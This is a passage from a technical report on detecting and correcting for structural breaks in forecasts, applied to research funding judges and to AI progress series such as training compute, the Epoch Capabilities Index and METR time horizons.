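A model with an indicator variable for each of 100 months would fit the record perfectly but explain nothing. Dividing the indicators into blocks avoids this because no single regression has to estimate them all. Doornik and colleagues tried this with 500 indicators for 250 quarters of inflation-adjusted US interest rates. The search kept 22, compared with about five expected by chance.

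The results still depend on the significance level. The table shows the false retentions that Castle and colleagues simulated and the chance of detecting the running example's drop after five months, calculated with the formula above.

| Significance level | False step indicators per 100 months | Chance of detecting the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 | 95% |
| 1% | 1.3 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 60% |

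A false step near the end of the record does more harm than a false impulse, because the forecast then relies on only the last few months. In the running example, the average of the last five errors must differ from the earlier average by at least 0.36 to pass the 1% test. A false step there would move the next forecast by at least that much, which is more than the standard deviation of the noise.

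The method has no minimum length for a regime, so it can search up to the last month. But this adds no information about that month, and Castle and colleagues list checking for shifts at the forecast origin as future work.

Outliers are also harder to identify in research payoffs because a few papers receive most of the citations. The usual thresholds assume normally distributed noise, so if extreme values are common, impulse indicators pick out too many ordinary results as outliers. For example, if the logarithm of a paper's payoff is normal with a standard deviation of 1, then 2.3% of papers are more than 2.63 standard deviations above the average payoff even when nothing has changed, compared with 0.4% under a normal distribution. Taking logarithms before the search would fix this example, but papers with no citations would need another method.

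Step indicators are also poor at describing a change in growth rate, because they represent it as a series of steps in the same direction. This is a drawback for measures of AI progress, where one possible break is an acceleration in 2024.

### Other ways to search for breaks

The usual alternative is a procedure by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. As Boldea and Hall describe it, the analyst tests for one break against none, then two against one, and stops when a further break is not significant. The procedure estimates few breaks, so it describes the record more simply than a search over hundreds of dummy variables does. But it has the trimming problem from the previous section, so it cannot distinguish a recent shift from a recent outlier.

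This procedure found shifts in 1966, 1972 and 1980 in US inflation-adjusted interest rates from 1961 to 1986. It missed all three in the longer series from 1947 to 2009, when each regime had to last at least 25 quarters. Step indicators found shifts near those dates in the longer series, as well as in 1986 and 2001.

This favours step indicators, but nobody knows the true number of shifts in interest rates, and the comparison comes from the method's developers. Of the 24 step indicators the search kept, 15 fell before 1952 or after 2004, when the series was unusually volatile, and some of these may reflect more noise instead of changes in the average. The standard thresholds for the Bai–Perron tests are also unreliable if the amount of noise changes. Boldea and Hall recommend calculating the thresholds from artificial records, which the analyst builds by multiplying each of the model's errors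 by a random number, such as 1 or −1.

Least angle regression starts with no indicators and adds them one at a time. In simulations with a 2σ shift and at least five months in the short regime, it found the exact date of a single shift 80–85% of the time, compared with 55–58% for the step-indicator search. However, it kept 5–6% of the irrelevant indicators. When the series moved to a new level and back twice, it kept about 16%, or about 16 false steps per 100 months.

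Bayesian change-point methods give a probability for each explanation instead of a yes or no. They start from how common lasting shifts are and update the probabilities with each outcome. Suppose one-off drops of 0.5 are five times as common as lasting ones, so a new drop has a 1 in 6 chance of being lasting. A second error of −0.5 from the judge would be four times as likely after a lasting shift as after a one-off. The table shows the result if the errors stay at −0.5.

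| Further errors of −0.5 | Chance of a lasting shift, starting from 1 in 6 | Starting from 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 80% |
| 2 | 76% | 94% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

If the next error is zero instead, a chance of a new regime that started at 1 in 6 falls to 5%. The starting figure matters most in the first month or two, when the laboratory has to decide. It should be based on how often earlier surprises in the field lasted, but a young field has had few surprises.

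### One striking paper or a better line of work

Suppose a line of work produces ten papers a month with an average payoff of 0.4, and one month the average jumps to 0.9. One paper may have returned 5.4 while the other nine returned the usual 0.4, or all ten may have returned 0.5 more than before. The median stays at 0.4 in the first case and rises to 0.9 in the second. A laboratory that keeps individual results can therefore tell the two cases apart after the first month, which it could not do from the averages alone.

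A single striking paper can still be the start of a new regime if other groups can use its method. Two kinds of experiment help to find out:

- Repeating the paper's experiment tests whether the result is real. In the terms of the first table, it can expose an additive outlier, but a real result may still be a one-off.
- Applying the method to other problems tests whether the line of work now yields more.

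Suppose a generally useful method succeeds on a new problem 60% of the time, and a method that happened to suit one problem succeeds 15% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds of a new regime over a one-off by four, as each further error of −0.5 did above, and each failure roughly halves them. Starting from a probability of 1 in 6, three successes raise it to 93%. The laboratory can try three problems at once, so it could have the answer within weeks or months, whereas citations might take three years. Three attempts by the paper's own authors would be weaker evidence, because others may find it hard to match their skill with the method.

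Knowing the cause of a surprise can make it clear even sooner whether the change will last. In the British money example, a forecaster who knew about the 1984 change in the law had good reason to expect a lasting rise in money holdings before one appeared in the data. The equivalent in research might be a new instrument or a public dataset that every group can use. A result that depended on a dataset its authors have used up is more likely to be a one-off.

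*Outliers in Time Series*, a 1988 US Census Bureau study, looked for such external causes. It fitted models to 60 of the bureau's monthly series and found outliers in 44 of them. Adjusting the data for the outliers increased the average forecast error in 13 of those 44 series, so correcting for an outlier can make forecasts worse even after an analyst has identified it.

After a shift, it is also easy to mistake an unrelated variable for the cause. In one simulation, Castle and colleagues gave a series a sudden shift of 4σ and added an unrelated variable that changed smoothly over the same period. Tests at the 1% level found the unrelated variable, or its square or cube, significant in 73–87% of trials. Adding a search over step indicators to the model cut the rate to 2–3%. A laboratory that attributes a jump in payoffs to growing computing power should first check whether a single step fits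 the record just as well. If it does, the record is not evidence that more computing power would raise payoffs further.

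## Dating breaks in machine learning's trend series

Researchers have dated breaks in a few of machine learning's longer data series, so one can compare when each break happened with when somebody first reported it. These series are only proxies for the payoffs that a learned research judge predicts. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input to research, and benchmark scores describe models that thousands of projects together produced. A break in one of these series is therefore only indirect evidence that a different kind of research has become worth doing.

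### Training compute

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI analyzed 15 systems in *AI and Compute* and found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. In 2019 Sastry and colleagues extended the record back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012. The faster growth coincided with the rise of deep learning.

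In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute for each group of systems in the table. The brackets give their uncertainty ranges.

| Systems | Number | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17–29) | 1.5-fold |
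| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4–9) | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (8–17) | 2.3-fold |

The large-scale group starts with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Systems in this group used roughly 100 times as much compute as the others. Sevilla and colleagues think this is because large companies had begun to pay for training.

Neither break date comes from a formal test. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump around 2010, and their doubling times barely change if they date the start of deep learning to 2012. They chose the large-scale systems by intuition and then found a statistical threshold that matched the choice. Among record-setting systems, the pace was the same before and after September 2015. The second break may therefore be the arrival of a new kind of system, while the pace of the old kind didn't change.

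Mixing the two kinds of system could explain most of the 2018 estimate. Suppose the compute of ordinary systems doubles every six months and large-scale ones start with 100 times as much. A line from an ordinary system in 2012 to a large-scale one in 2018 rises 18.6 doublings in 72 months, 12 from growth and 6.6 from the jump. That is one doubling every 3.9 months, although neither kind grew that fast. Lyzhov made the opposite mistake in 2021 when he compared the largest systems of 2017 and 2020, found that they differed by a factor of only 1.5, and argued that growth had stalled.

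Such errors become large when someone extrapolates. A forecaster who used the 3.4-month figure in 2018 would have expected compute to grow about 18,000-fold in four years, compared with 256-fold at one doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) concludes that many analyses built on the 2018 figure overstated the pace by about a factor of two. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

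### A bend in measured capabilities

Capabilities are harder to track than compute, because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the developer Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

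Epoch AI looked for a break in the ECI in three steps:

1. Keep only the models that set a new record. There were 17 of these among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025.
2. Try 5,000 possible dates. For each, fit two straight lines that meet on that date, and choose the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.
3. Compare the bent line with a single straight line using an information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each number it has to estimate. The lower score is better.

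The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. Progress was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% rise. Adding the bend cuts the squared errors by about 40%, which lowers the misfit term in both AIC and BIC by about 9. The second slope and the break date add a penalty of 4 under AIC and nearly 6 under the stricter BIC, so the bent line scores better under both. These penalties treat the date as a single ordinary parameter, but a search over 5,000 dates can fit noise more easily than one such parameter can, so the evidence is probably weaker than the scores suggest.

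The date is very uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, 90% of the break dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The range is wide mainly because there is little data from before the bend. Only six records predate it, and three came within eight weeks in the winter of 2021–22. GPT-4 is one of the other three, and the uncertainty interval for its estimated capability runs from 115 to 133 points, which is wider than two years of progress at the old rate.

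The break was hard to see at the time because forecasts from these early records were imprecise. A line fitted to the first seven, up to 9 April 2024, underpredicts OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, by 9 points. But those seven records scatter around the line by nearly 5 points, and a line fitted to so few records is uncertain a year ahead, so the forecast has a standard error of about 7 points. An error of 9 points a year after the break was therefore not unusual enough to count as forecast failure.

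Later changes to the data can also move the estimated date. The data behind the April estimate contain one entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 132.3 points and a date in May 2024. Epoch AI's newer data list two versions, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7. The earlier entry probably paired the May date with the September version's score. Correcting this point and refitting the line moves the bend about five weeks later, to mid-May, so this error alone doesn't explain the spring estimate.

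METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Epoch AI applied its own method to this series and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the trend line became 40% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

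### One break or two kinds of model

A bent line is one of several ways to model an acceleration in progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves: a straight line, a bent line, separate lines for two kinds of model, and five curves that steepen smoothly. The most extreme of the five, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the records up to June 2024 and measured the errors over later months. It then added one more observation, refitted and measured again, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the average error over the six months after each fitting date.

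Epoch AI looked for breaks in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress had accelerated on the first three, but a single straight line fitted WeirdML best.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fit the three accelerating measures best. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. They started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The label "reasoning model" covers several changes made within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer, so the split does not show which one caused the acceleration.

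The later Epoch AI analysis, which uses data up to the start of September 2026, dates the start of the faster trend to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Since then the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models up to early 2025.

The same events can produce both the April and September dates. In the later analysis, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other line on 12 September 2024 and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in early February. The earlier method required its two lines to meet, so it could not fit a jump and would tend to place the bend before the first reasoning model appeared.

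The choice of a separate line for reasoning models benefits from hindsight, which weakens it as a forecasting result. Epoch AI scored that curve on data outside the fitting period, but nobody could have drawn it in June 2024, because no reasoning models had come out. Several of the smoothly steepening curves also did well on individual measures, and if one of those is right, there is no break date to find.

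The three measures that accelerated mainly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI acknowledges that other abilities may not have sped up. WeirdML is weak evidence against a general acceleration, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues tested whether developers had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on others. This gap equals about two and a half months of progress and could be due to chance. They also dropped random sets of benchmarks, and the estimated yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of trials. But dropping benchmarks at random does not test for a bias that nearly all of them share, such as relying on questions with a single correct answer.

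### A possible new break at Anthropic

A more recent acceleration may be under way at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys. Its main estimate, as quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

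*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Most of that period comes after the 2024 bend, whichever estimated date is used. So if the estimate for Anthropic is right, its progress has roughly doubled from a pace that was already fast.

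Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

The growth rate of the public ECI record depends heavily on the end date. The record rose by 12.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. It then rose by 18.2 points a year, 1.4 times as fast, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But no model beat that record in the next twelve weeks, so the rate from October 2025 to the end of August 2026 was only 13.5 points a year. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last record in each period.

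Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. METR's data included three such models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Thezvi writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Since the causes shifted over the year, the acceleration may have been gradual, which would make October 2025 a convenient dividing line more than the date of a break.

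Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measure also covers tasks with clear answers, so it has the same limitation as the other indices.

### How long recognition took

The recognition lag is the time between a break and the first published statement that it had happened.

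| Series | Estimated break | First published statement | Recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, deep learning | 2010–2012 | 2018, with the earlier trend added in 2019 | 6–9 years |
| Training compute, large-scale systems | September 2015 | February 2022 | 6 years 5 months |
| ECI | April or September 2024 | December 2025 | 20 or 15 months |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | March 2025, as a possibility | 5 months |
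| Anthropic's version of the ECI | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months |

The lags are only as precise as the break dates. If the ECI's break came in March 2023, at the early end of Epoch AI's range, its lag was 33 months.

The lag for METR's series is short only if METR's first, tentative statement counts. Its original report, from March 2025, noted that the doubling time might have fallen in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, points out that only six data points supported this. METR became more confident after adding longer tasks to its test and removing flawed ones. A laboratory that relied on the first report could have acted most of a year earlier, but with a considerable risk of a false alarm.

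For training compute, most of the lag arose because nobody had put the figures into one series. The systems of 2012 to 2015 were public, and researchers could estimate their compute from published papers. The ECI had the same problem, since Ho and colleagues published their method in the same paper that first reported the April 2024 break. Collecting the data earlier would have shortened these lags more than a better statistical test.

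Insiders may have known about some of these breaks earlier. OpenAI presumably saw the scores of its first reasoning models before it released them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says that outsiders find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. He adds that Anthropic began the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. According to thezvi, Anthropic's documents gave estimates of the speed-up some weeks before METR's report, including one of at least 1.5 times.

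Even insiders with good data can disagree about whether a change has happened. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed this threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. METR published this view nearly four months later.

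### Why a simulation found a break in three months

Ho and colleagues also simulated how soon their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. In their main example, capabilities improve steadily from 2020 and then twice as fast from the start of 2027. They drew about 60 models a year, tested each on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and fitted a bent line to the estimated capabilities of the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was at least a set multiple of the slope before it.

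When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected a doubling in pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection about four times slower. The method was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

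The actual lag for the ECI was at least five times as long, and the method still had not identified a break. Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, with slopes of 0.35 and 0.69 units a year before and after it, but the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. This threshold is a poor test for a doubling because, if the pace has exactly doubled, random error puts the estimated ratio below 2 about half the time, however much data there is.

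The number of models does not explain the difference, because the real data also included about 60 a year. Two other features of the simulation made detection easier:

- **A longer past.** The example has seven years of data from before the break, while the ECI had little more than two. The detection formula given earlier assumes a well-known old average, and here the equivalent is a well-known old slope.
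- **Less noise.** The paper's example uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. The real records scatter around Epoch AI's bent line by about 2.9 ECI points, or 0.12 units. At the simulation's usual pace of 0.55 units a year, a doubling would take about a month to open a gap as large as the simulated noise, but nearly three months to match the real scatter.

When the pace did not change in the simulation, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, if one in five of the periods checked contained a real doubling and the method caught all of them, only about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag changes for further investigation, and suggest that tests designed for repeated use would be more reliable.

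Their simulation contains a single sudden break. Epoch AI notes in its summary that real accelerations might be more gradual, which would require other methods. The speed-up at Anthropic may be gradual, since METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time.

### What a research judge would have seen

A judge of AI research in 2024 would have faced a change more like the arrival of type B in the earlier example than the decline of type A. Models without reasoning kept improving at about 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as one of the last such models, scored 137.6, about 2 points above their trend line. A judge that forecast only work on these models would have had no forecast failure.

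The loss came from forgoing reasoning models, whose trend line was about 8 points higher when GPT-4.5 came out, a gap equal to more than a year of progress for other models. A laboratory with no reasoning projects could have learned this only from other groups' published results, the first of which appeared in September 2024. The later section "Can a break be foreseen?" considers whether anyone could have known sooner.

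Eight points on the ECI still does not measure the payoff of a research project, because the index leaves out the number of researchers who worked on each model and the cost of training and running it. Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer. The value of a change depends on the laboratory's goal as well. A laboratory that cared about tasks like those in WeirdML, with few attempts and no tools, would have had much less reason to move staff than the ECI suggested.

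## Correcting a model after a break

A forecaster who sees a run of errors in one direction can correct the forecasts before anyone knows when or why the break happened. Economic forecasters have long done this by adding an amount, called an add factor or an intercept correction, to their model's output. A common choice is the model's latest forecast error.

### Adding the last error

The judge's model for type A forecasts 0.5 + 0.5y(T) for next month. Its latest error was y(T) − (0.5 + 0.5y(T−1)). The sum of the two is

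y(T) + 0.5(y(T) − y(T−1)).

The fixed 0.5, which contained the outdated mean, cancels out. The corrected forecast is the latest payoff plus half of its change from the previous payoff.

Differencing leads to the same formula. The forecaster writes the model for one month and for the month before, then subtracts one from the other. The mean appears in both and disappears:

y(t) − y(t−1) = 0.5(y(t−1) − y(t−2)) + e(t) − e(t−1).

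With future noise set to zero, next month's expected change is half the latest change. In their 2016 review, Castle and colleagues show that the two methods also agree for systems of several variables linked by long-run relationships.

The table adds the corrected forecast to the earlier path after A's mean falls from 1 to 0.

| Months after the break | Expected payoff of A | Uncorrected forecast | Corrected forecast |
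|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The corrected forecast drops to 0.25 after the first poor payoff. That is below type B's 0.4, so the judge switches after one month, whereas the uncorrected judge never switches on this path.

The correction works even when the model's other parameters are also out of date. Suppose A's persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the same month as its mean falls. The corrected forecast still uses 0.5, but its average errors in the first three months are −0.1, −0.04 and −0.036. The uncorrected errors start at −0.1 and grow towards −0.5. Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, derive the general formula for these errors.

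### The gain and the cost

The latest error also contains the latest month's noise, which doesn't help predict next month. Hendry (2008) shows in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* that the error of a corrected forecast is the difference between two successive errors of the original model. In the example, this difference is e(T+1) − e(T), which has twice the variance of e(T+1) alone.

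A forecaster can reduce this noise by adding the average of several recent errors. The table gives the mean squared error of each method.

| Month | No correction | Latest error | Average of last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any break | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| First month after the break | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fifth and later | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

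If the bias is b, the uncorrected mean squared error is σ² + b², and correcting by the latest error makes it 2σ². This correction lowers the mean squared error when the bias is larger than the noise, as it is here (0.5 against 0.3). Correcting by the average of n errors lowers it when the bias is larger than σ/√n. The detection rule given earlier requires a bias about 2.5 times as large, so a correction can improve forecasts after shifts much too small to detect reliably.

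Correction looks better when judged by funding decisions than by mean squared error. Before the break, noise pushes the corrected forecast for A below 0.4 in about 10% of months, and the judge wrongly funds B. These mistakes lose only 0.03 a month on average. After the break, the uncorrected judge loses 0.23 a month compared with always funding B, and the corrected judge loses 0.03. Always correcting by the latest error therefore benefits the laboratory if more than about one month in eight follows a break that nobody has repaired. Judged by mean squared error, it would have to be more than one month in three.

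### Britain after 2008

Hendry and Mizon fitted a model of UK output growth to data from 1989 to 2007 and estimated its persistence at 0.54. With that estimate rounded to 0.5, the differenced version of their model has the same formula as the judge's. On the data before 2008, the differenced version had a larger typical error than the original model, 0.021 compared with 0.013. Over the first five quarters of 2008–2011, its typical error was smaller, 0.062 compared with 0.122.

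Castle and colleagues compared many more methods over the same period. They estimated their models on data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011. The table shows selected results in percentage points. A negative average error means the forecasts were too high on average.

| Method | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Growth predicted from its own past | −1.13 | 1.65 |
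| The same, with intercept correction | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Growth, inflation and interest rates together | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| The same, differenced | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| Smoothed correction, two quarters | −0.06 | 1.35 |
| Smoothed correction, four quarters | −0.09 | 1.80 |
| Repeat the last figure | −0.11 | 1.61 |

The differenced three-variable model uses the same estimates as the original, which was one of the worst forecasters in the comparison. Differencing improved the forecasts mostly by removing the bias.

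The smoothed versions work like the average of recent errors in the earlier table. Smoothing over four quarters was worse than no correction. Growth collapsed and recovered within a few quarters, so the older errors in the average were soon misleading. In the running example the new regime lasts, which favours a longer average. The ranking also changed for quarterly growth, where both smoothed versions did nearly as well as the plain correction.

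The last row matters because, in the running example, repeating last month's payoff would have a mean squared error of 0.12 once the series has settled, which beats the corrected judge. Correcting a model is useful only to the extent that the model still contains useful information. For annual UK growth, the corrected model was far better than repetition because it had learned that a fall in annual growth tends to continue for several quarters. For quarterly growth, the two were almost equal.

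These comparisons use figures published in July 2011, which forecasters did not have at the time. A corrected forecast is sensitive to mistakes in the newest figure. If the latest payoff is recorded as 0.1 too low, the judge's ordinary forecast falls by 0.05 and its corrected forecast by 0.15. Castle and colleagues accept that data revisions might make these methods less effective in practice.

They also report a case in which correction made forecasts worse. UK output fell by 6% in 2008–09, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to about 8%, and models fitted to data since 1865 forecast it well. Correcting four such models raised their typical errors for 2009–2014 by between 22% and 43%. Doubling the error variance of an unbiased forecast raises its typical error by 41%, so this is roughly the increase to expect from an unnecessary correction, although there were only six forecasts per model.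 In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, robust methods of this kind forecast best. To choose the best method for each series in 2008, a forecaster would have needed to know that output was about to shift relative to its model and that unemployment was not.

### An artificial shift at a known distance

Researchers can't move a break in real data to see how a method would have performed had it come earlier or later. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) moved the break in artificial monthly series instead. They generated each series twice from the same random numbers, once without a break and once with a single level shift of three standard deviations. Three methods then forecast the final 18 months.

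One method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Another, exponential smoothing, moves its estimate of the level by a fraction of each new error, so it corrects gradually. The third is a neural network that uses data from the 18 months before the forecast. The first row of the table gives each method's error without a break, on a scale where 1 is roughly the past error of repeating last year's value. The other rows show how much the break added to that error.

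| Position of the break | Repeat last year | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the forecast | 0 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

With only one month of data from the new level, all three failed. With six months, exponential smoothing had almost recovered, while the neural network's error was still nearly three times its normal size. This pattern is consistent with smoothing that moves the level by 30% of each error, which would remove 30% of a shift after one month and 88% after six.

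Smoothing was slightly less accurate even when the break was six years old. An old break makes the level look less stable than it is, which probably leads the method to overreact to noise. The network was the most accurate method without a break and the least accurate soon after one, so choosing a method by its accuracy on stable data would have led to the wrong choice for the months after a break.

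None of the three is an intercept-corrected model, so the test supports the principle of learning from recent errors more than any particular formula. Sprangers and colleagues also work for the company that develops the software they used to generate the series.

### Objections to correction

The correction always comes after the first miss. Hendry accepts that almost any statistical method will be wrong at the moment of the break. In one of Hendry and Mizon's simulations, a temporary break began just after the forecast origin. Differencing reduced the typical error over the last nine of ten forecasts from 3.8 to 2.0, but only from 6.6 to 5.5 over all ten. After differencing, the first forecast accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total squared error.

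How much this matters depends on how long the new regime lasts. In the running example, correcting by the latest error raises squared error by 0.09 in the first month and lowers it by 0.16 in each later month, so its total squared error is lower from the second month on. The laboratory loses nothing by staying with A for the first month, because A still yields 0.5 on average while it declines.

The objection that correction responds to noise is more serious. In the earlier example of a surprising month, A's observed payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. The corrected forecast for next month is 0.25, whatever caused the fall.

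| What happened | Expected payoff next month | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading was wrong | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| A had one bad month | 0.75 | 0 | +0.50 |
| A's mean fell from 1 to 0 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |

If the reading was wrong, the correction also overshoots in the following month, forecasting 1.25 for a payoff of 1. A similar problem occurs when a regime ends. If A's mean returns to 1 after six months, the old model is right again, but the corrected model's forecast is 0.5 too low in the first month. By then the corrected model has missed by 0.5 twice and the old model six times. If the bad regime had lasted only one month, the corrected model would still have missed twice, but the old model only once. Castle and colleagues note that many past forecast failures happened despite intercept corrections.

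The remaining objection is that a correction doesn't explain what changed. Hendry and Mizon simulated two different sets of changes to an intercept, a persistence and an outside influence. Both sets produced almost the same fall in a series, and a corrected model would follow the fall in either case without showing which changes had caused it. Hendry therefore warns against using the accuracy of a model's corrected forecasts as a reason to choose it for policy. A forecast that mainly extends recent outcomes would stay the same however strongly a government responded.

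A corrected judge can likewise show a laboratory that A now yields less than B. But the judge's forecast for A doesn't depend on team size, so it can't show whether A would recover if the laboratory doubled the size of its teams. Answering that requires a model of why yields fell, and the corrected forecast only gives the laboratory time to find one.

### Correcting a research judge

The simplest correction for a research judge is to move a threshold. In the earlier example, the older management judge labelled 45 of 120 ideas exceptional when only 30 belonged in the top tier. The laboratory can keep the judge's ranking and give the label only to the 30 highest-scoring ideas. This requires estimating only the share of ideas that now reach the top tier. With 120 outcomes, the standard error of a 25% share is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from the 37.5% that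 the judge labelled exceptional.

Moving a threshold leaves the ideas in the same order, so it cannot repair a ranking. In the earlier team-size example, where small teams began to do better, the judge's errors average zero, so a correction based on many projects would change nothing. Correcting by the latest error would be worse. If the last project had four people, its payoff was 1.0 below the forecast, and subtracting 1.0 from every forecast would put a one-person project at −0.4 when it is worth 1.1.

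If the laboratory knows which kinds of work have changed places, it can correct each kind separately, as the judge does for type A, but this takes more outcomes. When outcomes are split evenly between two kinds of work, the estimated gap between the kinds has twice the standard error of the overall average, so estimating the gap as precisely as the average takes four times as many outcomes.

If nobody knows which features of an idea have gained or lost value, the laboratory has to retrain the judge on new outcomes. The recent management judge learned from thousands of decisions, whereas about a hundred would be enough to move a threshold.

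Because payoffs arrive twelve months late, neither repair has any effect in the first year after the break. In month 13 the judge receives the first poor payoff, the corrected forecast falls to about 0, and the judge switches.

The lag also makes the correction noisier, because the judge is now forecasting a year ahead and an error of 0.1 in the intercept becomes an error of 0.2 in the long-run mean. With no break, correcting by the latest error raises the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.48, and the judge wrongly abandons A in about 16% of months. Averaging the last four errors reduces that share to about 2%, but delays the switch after a real break by two months. The delay reduces the payoff by about 0.8, while the steadier forecast adds about 0.08 a month in normal times, so the longer average is better if breaks are more than about ten months apart.

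## Combining forecasts as insurance

If a laboratory suspects a break but can't confirm one, it can average its two forecasts for type A, one corrected by the latest error and one uncorrected, instead of choosing between them. Forecasters call this forecast combination, or pooling.

The average has half the bias of the uncorrected forecast and half the extra noise of the corrected one. Squaring turns each half into a quarter, so the mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.09/4 = 0.1125 without a break and 0.1125 + 0.25/4 = 0.175 after one. The last two columns show how much payoff the judge loses each month compared with always funding the better type. The "after a break" figures leave out the first few months, when A's payoff is still falling.

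| Forecast for A | Squared error, no break | Squared error, after a break | Payoff lost, no break | Payoff lost, after a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Corrected | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Average of the two | 0.1125 | 0.175 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

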